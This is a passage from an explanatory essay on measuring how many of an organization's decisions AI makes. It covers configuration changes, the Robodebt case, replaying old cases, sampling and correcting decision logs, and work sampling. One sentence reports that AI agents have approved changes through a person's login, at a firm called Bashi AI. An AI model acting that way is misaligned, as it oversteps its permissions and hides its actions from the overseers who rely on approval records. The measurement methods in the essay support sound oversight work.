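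The edit is a configuration decision, meaning a change to a rule, threshold, prompt, model or permission that alters how an organization decides many later cases. A manager might make an equally small change by adding a sentence to an AI model's prompt telling it to treat gaps in employment as a warning sign, switching to a newer version of the model, or raising the largest loan the model can grant from $10,000 to $25,000. Raising the loan limit could move hundreds of decisions from clerks to the model without changing any outcome.

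### From caseworkers to system designers

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described how computers had moved discretion from caseworkers to the people who design systems. In one of their two cases, the Dutch system of student grants, officials once had a great deal of freedom. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The department brought in computers in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s an official did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

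The discretion now lay with system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who had to choose how to define vague terms and turn the law into decision trees. When they programmed the rules on students' travel expenses, they adopted a reading of the law that the administrative court later rejected. A student's case record would have contained the amount of the grant, but not that somebody had chosen between two readings.

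The other case was speeding fines. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Under the new system, cameras recorded the offence and computers issued a fixed fine whatever the circumstances. Whoever chose the fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour too fast therefore decided what every driver caught doing so would be fined.

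Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to large agencies that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and they expected the shift to come most easily where the law has an if-then structure. A lender's rules on income and debt fit that description well. But the original choice may be hard to trace. Van der Aalst points out in *Mining Bureaucracy Debt* that rules become less visible once an organization encodes them in software, that the reasons for them may be undocumented, and that the people responsible may have left.

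### One choice behind Australia's Robodebt notices

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments from people on welfare. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office held only yearly figures. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*, the scheme divided the yearly income by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result did not match what the person had reported. Debt notices went to 526,000 people.

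The system was designed to treat that average as evidence of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. This works only for people with steady earnings, and The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that students were especially unlikely to have them. A hypothetical student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then stop working and receive benefits for the second half. The student's yearly income would be A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Even if the student truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, the system would find A$13,000 of undeclared income.

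The student's case record might look like this:

| Date | Activity | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October | Compare tax and benefit records | Data-matching system |
| 4 October | Send letter about the discrepancy | Mail service |
| 7 November | Calculate and raise debt | Debt system |
| 8 November | Send debt notice | Mail service |

An analyst would correctly count one decision, made on 7 November without human input. Doing the same for every other recipient would give an accurate automation rate but no information about the decision to use averages. The AI share would be zero because Robodebt was not technically an AI system, as a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* points out.

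A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), was needed to find out who chose averaging. It obtained over 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Department of Human Services had developed the proposal. In early 2015 the Department of Social Services repeatedly warned that the proposal might require a change in the law. On 20 February the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned this possibility, and he agreed that officials should develop the proposal further. But the version that eventually reached Cabinet did not disclose the intended use of averaging, as the Law Society Journal reports in *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*, and the commission found that version misleading.

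No single person or body can be recorded as the decider. Officials designed the calculation, and a minister who had notice of a possible legal problem let the work continue. Cabinet had formal authority over the scheme, but its papers left out the most important choice, the use of averaging. A register that named Cabinet would correctly show who had authority, but it would wrongly imply that Cabinet had considered averaging. The Royal Commission concluded that the method, as the department used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the law.

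"Robodebt" also covers several versions of the process. BTW Media lists a manual programme that began in 2015, an online one from 2016, and later changes that involved staff more. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, records another configuration decision in November 2019, when the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on the basis of averaging. Pooling all the debts from 2015 to 2019 would mix processes with quite different amounts of human input. BTW Media also says that a Senate report warned against confusing the letters that opened an inquiry with the debt notices that might follow. Counting the letters as debts would overstate the number of decisions.

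### Tracing a change and replaying old cases

To find configuration decisions and measure their effects, an analyst can work through five steps:

1. Gather the records of changes. These include change tickets (the requests staff file before altering a system), code history, saved versions of rules and prompts, changes to permissions, and suppliers' notices about new models.
2. Put the changes in order of when they took effect, and stamp each logged decision with the versions in force when the system made it.
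3. Take a fixed set of past cases and run them under the old and new versions, using the data the organization held at the time.
4. Count the outcomes that flip, separately in each direction, and the cases that move to a different decider.
5. Record who proposed the change, who wrote it and who approved it.

The analyst replays the lender's 10,000 decided applications under the new debt limit. Of these, 600 came from people whose debts were between 45% and 50% of income. These applications went on to the AI model or to staff under the old limit, but the rule engine refuses them all under the new one.

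| Who decided under the old limit | Applications affected | Granted before, refused now | Refused both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model alone | 350 | 240 | 110 |
| Clerk approving an AI recommendation | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Person | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 200 |

The change flips 400 of the 10,000 outcomes, or 4%. If similar applicants keep coming, it will keep flipping about 4% of outcomes until somebody changes the limit again. The other 200 applicants get the same answer as before, but a different decider gives it.

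These moves also affect the estimates. Fixed rules now settle 6,100 applications instead of 5,500, and the model alone settles 2,150 instead of 2,500. The AI share falls from 25% to 21.5%, while the share of applications with no human input rises from 80% to 82.5%. The lender only tightened a rule that applies before the model runs, but an analyst who saw just those two shares might conclude that it had lost some confidence in its model.

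Comparing the refusal rate before and after each change would be much easier, and it would work for the debt limit because every flip is from a grant to a refusal. It works badly for a new model, which can flip decisions in both directions. Suppose an updated credit model turns 250 refusals into grants and 150 grants into refusals. That is also 400 flips, but the number of grants rises by only 100, or one percentage point, which could easily result from a change in who applied.

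Some decisions are hard to replay. If the lender raised its debt limit to 55% instead, some applicants whom the rule engine used to refuse would go on to the model or a clerk. The model can score them only if the lender has their credit files, and the lender may never have fetched files for applicants it was going to refuse. Software can't replay a clerk's decision either, so the analyst would have to ask clerks to decide a sample of those applications, or report the number as unknown.

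A language model may give different answers to the same application on different runs. The analyst should therefore run the old version twice and count how often the answers differ. If they differ in 100 of 10,000 cases, and the old and new versions differ in 500, then the versions differ in only about 400 more cases than chance would produce.

Measuring the effect of two changes made in the same week takes three replays, one with each change alone and one with both. Adding the separate figures can overstate the combined effect. If the new debt limit alone flips 400 outcomes and a new model alone flips 300, the two together might flip only 600, because 100 applicants would have been refused under either change.

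### Changes that the records miss

The method depends on a record of each change, and some important changes leave none. A lender that buys access to an AI model may request it by a general name and receive whichever version the supplier currently runs under that name. If the supplier updates the model, the lender's code history won't show it, because the lender hasn't changed anything. Agent traces can include the model version that produced each answer, so they may reveal the update if the supplier gives it a new label.

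A more dependable check is to send the model the same made-up applications every day and watch for changes in its answers. If an update flips 4% of outcomes, a set of 100 applications has a 98% chance of containing at least one flip (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰), assuming the set resembles the real applications and the model otherwise answers consistently. Even if the supplier has withdrawn the old version by the time the lender notices, the analyst can run old applications through the new model and compare its answers with the logged outcomes.

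Models that retrain continuously cause a different problem, because each retraining changes the model in ways nobody chose. Facebook was already retraining its search, news feed and spam models on fresh data and distributing them as configuration updates in 2015, according to BestHub's *Facebook Configuration Management*, a series of translated summaries of the company's research paper. People choose the training method and the data sources, but the new weights depend on what users did recently. If a lender's model retrained daily and each update flipped 10 of 10,000 outcomes, no single update would attract attention. The 364 updates between the first and last day of a year could still have flipped up to 3,640 outcomes, or almost none if later updates reversed earlier ones. The lender could find out only by replaying the cases with the first and last versions, so it has to keep old copies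 of the model.

Emergency edits are hard to trace because people in a hurry often don't record them at the time. During a fraud attack at 2 a.m., an engineer might halve the largest loan available online by editing the live database, then file the ticket the next morning or forget it. Van der Aalst recommends comparing process behaviour across periods and points to existing methods for detecting when a process has changed. An analyst could use these to find the sudden jump in refusals at 2 a.m. and ask staff about it. The jump alone wouldn't show that someone had changed the limit, because an advertising campaign that attracted riskier applicants could also produce one.

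Even a well-documented change can be hard to match to cases if the company introduces it gradually. The Morning Paper's *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2015), another summary of the same research paper, describes how a new feature might go first to 1% of Facebook's employees, then to 10%, then to all of them, and then to 5% of users in one region, with the 1% or 5% picked at random. If a lender did the same, two people who applied in the same minute could face different rules. Facebook's servers also kept a local copy of their settings, which could be out of date, and used it if the update service failed. The date of a change is therefore a poor guide to which version applied to a particular case, and it is far better for the system to record the version when it makes each decision.

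### Who makes the changes

Facebook's figures are old but unusually detailed. Thousands of engineers changed the site's configuration thousands of times a day. These changes could turn features on and off, shift traffic between data centres or set the conditions for an alarm. Most had nothing to do with decisions about people. According to BestHub, software submitted 39% of the changes, and automation made about 89% of the changes to raw configuration files, which Facebook's system stored without compiling them from code. About half of all updates altered only one or two lines, which would be enough to change the lender's 50 to 45.

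The 39% is an automation rate and doesn't show how many changes AI made, because the software in 2015 was mostly scripts and tools following fixed rules. People may still have taken part in the rest of the process, since Facebook put configuration changes through the same review as code changes.

Software can also decide whether a person's change takes effect. *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, a later, undated account by an engineer at Meta, Facebook's parent company, describes a system that tries each change on a few machines and blocks it if their performance gets worse. Another program measures how often each test blocks a harmless change, and the system skips unreliable tests. Fixed rules therefore decide which changes go ahead and which tests they have to pass.

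More recent figures from Google are for code in general, much of which isn't decision rules. AI generated 75% of Google's new code by 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then reviewed it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research and development while humans remain involved.

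The 75% and the 88% are compatible, since a person can direct a change without writing any of it. The analyst should therefore record separately who proposed, wrote and approved each change. A company would attribute most of its changes to AI if it recorded only the writer, but might attribute nearly all of them to people if it recorded only the approver. The analyst should also check the approver's name, because agents sometimes approve changes through a person's login, as they did at Bashi AI. The remaining 12% of changes apparently went ahead without a person steering or contributing, but the figure does not show how many of those a person approved.

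### Finland's deployment decisions

Since May 2023, Finland's Act on Information Management in Public Administration has required a public authority to make a formal deployment decision before it starts deciding cases automatically. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, automated decisions must follow processing rules based on the law and on the authority's own prior judgment. They are allowed only in cases that need no individual discretion, or in which an official has already exercised it. These conditions suit fixed rules much better than a model that learns its criteria from past cases.

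A deployment decision gives an analyst a dated document in which a named authority takes responsibility for a set of rules. Such a document was very hard to find for Robodebt. It is less useful for tracing later edits unless the authority keeps it up to date. The requirement also applies only to public bodies, so the lender would not need one.

Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission similarly recommended that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. It also called for standards on documenting important decisions and discussions. For compliance measures like Robodebt, it wanted departments to document the basis for their assumptions.

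### Whether a human-set rule counts as human input

One could argue that every automated decision has human input if people write the rules. The British regulator's example of a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept rests on this argument, which is persuasive for simple rules. Whoever set the debt limit at 45% knew that the software would refuse an applicant at 47%. A clerk applying the limit by hand would have made the same decision more slowly.

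The argument is too broad as a general claim about automated decisions. The lender's board approved the handbook that its clerks follow, but nobody would say the board considered each application a clerk refuses. The argument would also make the automation rate zero in every organization, including the Swedish agencies that made 121 million decisions in 2019 without a case officer. It is more useful to count the refusal of the applicant at 47% and the change to the limit as separate decisions. The change had human input, but the refusal had none, because nobody did anything on that case.

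The people who set the rules still bore considerable responsibility, even though no one looked at many of the debts. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of the scheme as "extremely rigid", unable to move outside its defined actions. Every wrong debt that came from averaging followed from a choice people had made, and simple arithmetic would have shown them how it would affect a student with six months' work.

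The argument is weaker when nobody could have foreseen the outcome. The lender's staff choose the credit model's training data and the cut-off for its scores, but they can't tell from those choices which applicants the model will refuse. A replay lets them foresee some of the outcomes. If the head of credit looked through the 400 flipped applications before approving the new debt limit, those refusals reflect a human judgment about people in that position. If nobody ran the replay, the head of credit approved the limit without seeing which applicants it would affect.

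The AI share of logged decisions is an even weaker measure when AI makes the change. Suppose an AI agent that monitors unpaid loans proposes the 45% limit, a coding agent writes the edit, and a manager approves it within seconds without seeing the replay. The case log is identical to the one produced when the head of credit studied all 400 applications. The AI share falls to 21.5% either way, because the rule engine, which is not AI, has taken over 350 cases from the model. Yet when the AI agents make the change, AI has in effect settled 400 more outcomes.

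A person chose to deploy the two agents, but probably had no debt limit in mind, let alone any of the 400 applicants. The manager's approval is the last point at which a person could have intervened, and an analyst can test it in much the same way as the clerks' approvals.

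## Sampling logged decisions and correcting for errors

The imaginary lender's log marks 8,000 of its 10,000 loan decisions, or 80%, as having no human input. Counting them doesn't require a sample, but the log marks some decisions wrongly, for example where a script used a clerk's login. *Mining Uncertain Event Data in Process Mining* (2019) attributes missing and altered event data to system faults and human data-entry errors.

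To find out who really made a decision, someone has to read the file and talk to the staff. If that takes half an hour and two people do it independently, checking all 10,000 decisions would take 10,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work. Checking 400 would take 400 hours. The analyst can therefore count decisions using the whole log and check a sample to estimate how wrong the log is.

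### What to sample, and from which list

The sampling unit should be the decision, because the AI share is a share of decisions. If an AI agent makes 40 tool calls to settle one claim and 2 to settle another, a randomly chosen call is 20 times as likely to come from the first claim. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled individual tool calls because Anthropic had no reliable way to group its customers' calls into sessions, so the sample overrepresents agents that make many calls, such as those that edit code repeatedly.

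The sampling frame should have one row per decision, with its date, amount, route and system version. A decision-rights register helps the analyst check that no kind of decision is missing. The analyst must remove duplicates, since a decision listed twice is twice as likely to be picked. Rows with no named account must be kept, because dropping them would limit the estimate to decisions with a recorded actor.

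The sampling frame must also include refusals. In SNAP, the US food benefits programme, states review a monthly sample of households that receive benefits and another of households whose benefits they denied, suspended or ended, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service. Federal regulations published in the eCFR require states to document fully how they built the frame, so that federal officials can check it.

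### How many decisions to check

For a simple random sample, the number of decisions needed is

*n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the expected share, *d* is the margin of error and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is 0.5, so an analyst with no idea of the answer should use that value. For a margin of 5 percentage points, MacEwan University's *10.4 Margin of Error and Sample Size Calculation for Proportion* works this out as 384.16 and rounds it up to 385. A margin of 2 points takes 2,401. If the analyst is confident that the share is near 80%, the numbers fall to 246 and 1,537.

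The size of the organization barely affects how many decisions the analyst must review. A bank with ten million decisions needs the same 385 reviews, and the lender with 10,000 needs about 370. But each group that gets its own estimate needs its own sample, so a margin of 5 points for each of ten branches could take nearly 3,850 reviews.

The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Sample Size Calculator Help* stresses that the formula gives the number of completed responses. If coders can't classify one file in ten, the analyst must draw 428 to complete 385. Drawing more files doesn't remove the bias if the unclassified ones differ from the rest, perhaps because the clerks who handled them have left. If 20 of 400 files remain unclassified, the AI share in the sample could vary by 5 percentage points depending on how those 20 were decided, and the analyst should report that range as well as the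 margin of error.

### Strata and weights

In a simple random sample of 400, about 220 reviews would go to fixed-rule decisions, nearly all of which the log probably marks correctly. It is more efficient to divide the frame into groups, called strata, and sample more heavily where the answer is in doubt. For a given total sample size, the margin of error is smallest when each stratum's sample is proportional to *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *N* is the number of decisions in the stratum and *p* is a guess at the share with no human input. This assumes that every review takes the same effort.

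| Route in the log | Decisions | Guessed share with no human input | Proportional sample | Most efficient sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 5,500 | 99% | 220 | 120 |
| AI model alone | 2,500 | 95% | 100 | 120 |
| Clerk approves an AI recommendation | 1,200 | 30% | 48 | 120 |
| Person decides | 800 | 6% | 32 | 40 |

The 30% allows for a script that approves recommendations through clerks' logins. If these guesses are about right, the margin of error for the whole lender is 3.7 percentage points with a simple random sample, 2.1 with the proportional sample and 1.8 with the most efficient one. Bad guesses would widen the margin but wouldn't bias the estimate.

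The sample is now deliberately unrepresentative, so the analyst has to weight each decision by the inverse of its chance of selection. An approval had a chance of 120 in 1,200 and stands for 10 decisions. A fixed-rule decision stands for about 46. Suppose the coders find this:

| Route | No human input, in the sample | Weight | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 119 of 120 | 45.8 | 5,454 |
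| AI model alone | 114 of 120 | 20.8 | 2,375 |
| Clerk approves an AI recommendation | 36 of 120 | 10 | 360 |
| Person decides | 2 of 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 271 of 400 | | 8,229 |

The weighted share is 82%, compared with 68% (271 out of 400) without weights. The same files can give the AI share if the coders also record whether a person, fixed rules or a model settled each outcome.

### Sampling by monetary value

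Auditors often give large items a higher chance of selection. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023) sets out how national authorities may do this when they audit spending from EU funds. In monetary-unit sampling, each item's chance of selection is proportional to its value.

Suppose a company has paid €10 million in invoices and wants to check 50. Dividing €10 million by 50 gives an interval of €200,000. Five invoices are larger than that and total €1.9 million, so the auditor checks all five. The remaining €8.1 million, divided by the remaining 45 checks, gives a new interval of €180,000. The auditor lists the remaining invoices, picks a random euro from the first €180,000, and selects the invoices containing that euro and every 180,000th euro after it. An invoice for €45,000 has a 25% chance of selection, and one for €450 has a 0.25% chance.

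This method suits an analyst who wants to know how much money moved without human input, but it is a poor way to estimate the share of decisions. The €450 invoice would get a weight of 400 and the €45,000 invoice a weight of 4, so a few small invoices could change the estimate a lot. Items with no value can't be selected at all, and the EU rules put them in a separate population. A lender would therefore have to sample by the amount requested, because a refused loan pays out nothing.

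The EU's sample sizes aren't a good model either. The rules require at least 30 items, let authorities stop at 50 where a programme's controls work well, and allow confidence levels as low as 60% for highly reliable systems. With 50 randomly chosen decisions, the margin of error for a share near one half would be 14 percentage points at 95% confidence.

### Reading the files

Two coders should classify each sampled decision separately, recording who carried it out, who settled the outcome, what a person contributed and which evidence they relied on, including any sign that an approval involved a real review. They need a "cannot tell" option and should not see how the log or an AI classifier labelled the decision. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of AI recommenders that sometimes suggest items missing from the catalogue, reports that its labelling form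 showed an AI judge's verdict, which biased the human labels toward it.

Raw agreement can overstate how reliable coders are. If each coder finds no human input in 80% of files, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For coders who agree on 93% of files, kappa is (0.93 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.78. A third person can settle the 28 of the 400 files on which they disagree. The number of disagreements is worth publishing because different ways of settling them could change the sample's share by up to 7 percentage points.

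### Decisions that share a cause

Suppose version 3.2 of the lender's workflow software records some automatic refusals under a clerk's name. Every decision made with that version is exposed to the same fault, so after reading a few of them a coder learns little from the next. A random sample from the whole year can account for this because it draws decisions from each version in proportion to their number. The formula understates the uncertainty when an analyst, to save travel or interview time, chooses a few versions or branches and reads many files from each.

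The usual adjustment for clustering divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of files per cluster and *ρ* measures how similar decisions within a cluster are. With 40 files from each of ten branches and a *ρ* of only 0.05, the divisor is 2.95. The 400 files then give about as much precision as 136 independent ones, and the worst-case margin of error rises from 4.9 points to 8.4. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends using the bootstrap with redraws that match the sampling design. The bootstrap recalculates the estimate on many random redraws of the data, and if the analyst sampled whole branches, each redraw should pick whole branches too.

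Any forecast for next year depends mainly on how many system versions the sample covers, because even ten thousand decisions by one version record only that version's behavior.

### When the sample contains none

If coders read 300 fixed-rule decisions and find no human input, the usual formula for the margin of error gives zero, which can't be right. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives a better limit from the chance of seeing no events in *n* decisions, (1 − *π*)ⁿ, where *π* is the true rate. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 0.99% for 300 decisions. A good approximation is 3/*n*, known as the rule of three.

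The lender could therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1%, or 55, of its 5,500 fixed-rule decisions had human input. Finding one such decision among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The rule also assumes that the coders recognize human input whenever they see it. If they recognize it only 80% of the time, the limit after finding none is about 1.2%. If all 300 decisions came from one branch, the rule gives no reliable limit for the other branches.

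### Correcting the log with its error rates

An analyst may already know how often the log is wrong, perhaps from an earlier check. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test, turns those error rates into a corrected share. Let *θ* be the true share of decisions with no human input. The log correctly marks a fraction *q*₁ of those, and a fraction *q*₀ of the decisions that did have human input. The share it marks as having none is then

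*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*)

and, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* shows, rearranging gives

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)

The lender's log marks 80% of decisions as having no human input. Suppose a check finds that the log correctly marks 95% of the decisions that had no human input and 90% of those that did. The corrected share is (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1), or about 82%. Out of 10,000 decisions, the log misses about 412 that had no human input and wrongly includes about 176 that did. These errors partly cancel, so the log's share is off by only about 2 points despite nearly 600 wrong marks. The share could be much further off for a single branch where most errors are of the same kind.

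The 95% and 90% are estimates too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, allow for this with the variance

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

where *n* is the number of log entries, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of checked decisions with and without human input. The margin is 1.96 times the square root. These figures leave out a small-sample adjustment and treat the year's 10,000 decisions as a sample of what the lender's process produces:

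| Basis for the error rates | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| Known exactly | 82% ± 0.9 points |
| 400 checks (330 without human input, 70 with) | 82% ± 2.9 points |
| 100 checks (82 without, 18 with) | 82% ± 5.5 points |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the check, so adding another year of log entries would hardly help. Software that reports only the narrow interval is easy to find. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, several common methods assume the error rates are known, and the interval Rogan and Gladen first proposed avoids that assumption but performs poorly.

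The correction becomes unstable as *q*₀ + *q*₁ approaches 1, where the log is no better than guessing. It can also fail when the checked sample contains few cases of one kind. In the audit of AI recommenders, one catalogue had only three labelled items that were truly missing, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

A subtler mistake is to sample separately from each group the log marks and then calculate the error rates from the raw counts. Suppose coders check 200 decisions marked as having no human input and 200 marked as having some. They would find that about 196 in the first group and 41 in the second truly had none. In the raw counts, the log appears correct for 83% of the decisions truly without human input (196 of 237) and 98% of those truly with it (159 of 163). Putting those rates into the formula gives a corrected share of 97%. If the analyst instead weights the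 first group by 40 and the second by 10, the number of logged decisions each checked one represents, the share is 82.5% (8,250 of 10,000).

### Error rates from somewhere else

Reusing error rates from an earlier check saves a lot of reading. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimate stays unbiased even if the true share has changed since the check, provided the error rates haven't. A lender that moved many more decisions to software this year could therefore use last year's check, as long as its log is no better or worse at recording who acted.

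That condition often fails when comparing two groups. Suppose the lender buys a second company where more robots use employees' logins, so the log correctly marks only 85% of the decisions made with no human input. The true share there is 86%, but the log would show 74.5%. Correcting that figure with the lender's error rates gives 76%. The second company would seem 6 points less automated than the lender, although it is 4 points more automated.

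Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data, using AI judges to mark two language models' answers to exam questions. In biology, the judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Applying the same correction to both models then identified the wrong one as more accurate, with high confidence. In simulations with a weak judge, correcting with shared error rates could give worse results than no correction. Before comparing companies or branches, the analyst should check at least some files from each.

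### Letting AI classify the records

Coders can read 400 files, but an AI model could read all 10,000, including the free-text notes that no simple rule can classify. Its labels will contain errors. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses the human-checked sample to measure the average error and subtract it:

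estimate = AI's share in the unchecked files + (coders' share − AI's share in the checked files)

Suppose the AI classifier finds no human input in 75% of the 9,600 unchecked files. In the random sample of 400 files that the coders checked, the classifier finds none in 304 (76%) and the coders find none in 328 (82%). The estimate is 75 + (82 − 76), or 81%. The reason for the classifier's bias doesn't matter because, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the method is unbiased even when the predictions are biased. Survey statisticians already knew the version for averages as the difference estimator.

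The gain in precision depends on how often the classifier is wrong about individual files. If it is wrong on 40 of the 400, the margin is 3.2 points, compared with 3.8 for the coders' sample alone. If it is wrong on 100, the margin is 4.9, and the analyst would have done better to ignore it. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the AI's contribution by a weight, *λ*, which shrinks as the classifier gets worse:

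estimate = coders' share + *λ* × (AI's share in the unchecked files − AI's share in the checked files)

| Method | AI wrong on 40 of 400 | AI wrong on 100 of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Coders' sample alone | ± 3.8 points | ± 3.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 3.2 | ± 4.9 |
| PPI++ | ± 2.7 (*λ* = 0.61) | ± 3.6 (*λ* = 0.22) |

SNAP provides an official precedent for this correction, using a calculation of the same form with state officials in place of the AI. Federal reviewers recheck a subsample of the cases a state has already reviewed, according to the eCFR. They then adjust the federal result by the difference between the state's findings in its full sample and in the subsample, multiplied by a regression coefficient that corresponds to *λ* (the eCFR gives the equations).

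Prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice when the checked files are a random sample of the decisions being counted. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, it has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the labels are perfect. If the lender used the log's own marks as the predictions and the same 400 checks, its margin would be 2.5 points instead of 2.9. The gap is far wider with poor classifiers. Chen and colleagues used two AI models to predict which of two chatbots' answers people had preferred, with human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen.

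The preference reverses if the checked files come from a period with a different true share, because prediction-powered inference is then biased, as Lee and colleagues show. If the analyst sampled some strata more heavily, each checked file's correction needs the same inverse-probability weight as before.

### AI judging AI's share

Anthropic used its model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents, and Claude labeled 73% as having a human in the loop in some way. If the calls were independent, the sampling margin would be about 0.1 percentage points. But a manual check showed that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, though it was nearly always right when it labeled them as having none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

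Suppose, for illustration, that Claude misclassified one in five calls without a human as having one. The 27% it classified as having no human would then be four-fifths of the true share, so the true share would be 34%, and the share with a human would be 66%. Carefully checking a few hundred records can reveal an error like this, which would go unnoticed in a million unchecked ones. Anthropic also couldn't see whether customers later reviewed an agent's work in their own systems, and any such reviews would make the 73% classified as having a human too low.

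Using AI to measure how much AI decides is circular. A classifier might treat an agent's summary ("reviewed and approved") as evidence that a person was involved. It might also come from the same developer as the system it is judging, and therefore share some of its blind spots. The audit of AI recommenders tested for this kind of favouritism because its judge came from the same company as one of the four recommenders. It found almost identical bias for that recommender and the other three. This is reassuring, but the test covered only one judge and one fairly simple task, and the result may not hold for case notes that an agent wrote itself.

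Human labels anchor the audit's AI judge, and the audit reports the remaining error. This answers the charge of circularity only if the human labels are independent of the AI's. Suppose the lender's coders see the AI's label first and go along with it in half of the 40 files where it is wrong. The measured error falls from 6 points to 3, and the estimate falls from 81% to 78%. The estimate is now less accurate, but its margin shrinks from 3.2 points to 2.3 because the AI seems more accurate than it is.

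The coders should therefore read the original files without AI summaries. When the notes are the only evidence of what the clerks did, the coders should ask the clerks. The analyst should finish adjusting the classifier's prompt before drawing the 400 files. If the analyst tunes the prompt until the classifier agrees with those files, the analyst can no longer use them to estimate how often it is wrong on the other 9,600.

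## Sampling working time to find decisions that no system logs

Checking a sample of files works only for decisions that left a file. The lender's collections officers agree payment holidays by phone, and the figure of 2,000 a year was a guess. Bigger decisions can leave just as little record. *Structured Observation as a Method to Study Managerial Work* (Mintzberg, 1970) describes a composite executive who, in one morning phone call, hears that the other side wants thirteen million and tells a vice-president to offer no more than ten but be ready to settle for twelve.

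Work sampling can find decisions that no system logs. At random moments, an observer checks what people are doing or asks them, and the share of those moments spent on an activity estimates the share of working time it takes.

### From looms to school nurses

The statistician L. H. C. Tippett developed the method in the 1930s while working at a textile research institute in Manchester. An observer walked through a mill and noted at a glance whether each loom was running or stopped, without using a stopwatch. If a loom was stopped in 60 of 400 glances, the looms were idle about 15% of the time.

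Its best-documented use today is in US schools. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for some health services there, but a school nurse also does work that it doesn't cover. States therefore ask staff what they were doing at random moments and use the answers to work out how much of the payroll to claim. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, sets out the rules in *Delivering Services in School-Based Settings* (2023):

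| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Precision | ±5 percentage points at 95% confidence |
| Sample size | At least 385 valid responses, so CMS suggests drawing 443 moments |
| Notice | Ideally none, at most two days |
| Time to respond | Up to two days |
| Response rate | 85%, or every missing response counts as work Medicaid doesn't cover |

The 385 comes from the same formula used for sampling files. States that can't meet the two-day limits may propose other limits and give their reasons, according to CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

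The penalty for missing responses can be large. Suppose staff answer 350 of 443 moments (79%), and 140 of those answers (40%) report Medicaid work. The state must count the other 93 moments as non-Medicaid work, which cuts the share to 32%. This rule makes sense for a programme in which states gain from a high figure, but in a study of AI, counting missing answers as "no AI" would make the estimate too low. With the same numbers, an analyst would have to report a range of 32% to 53% or collect the missing answers.

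CMS also expects states to keep the random seed, the starting number that software used to generate the moments, so that auditors can reproduce the sample. Federal auditors have repeatedly recommended that states return money because they couldn't provide the seed.

### A study for the lender

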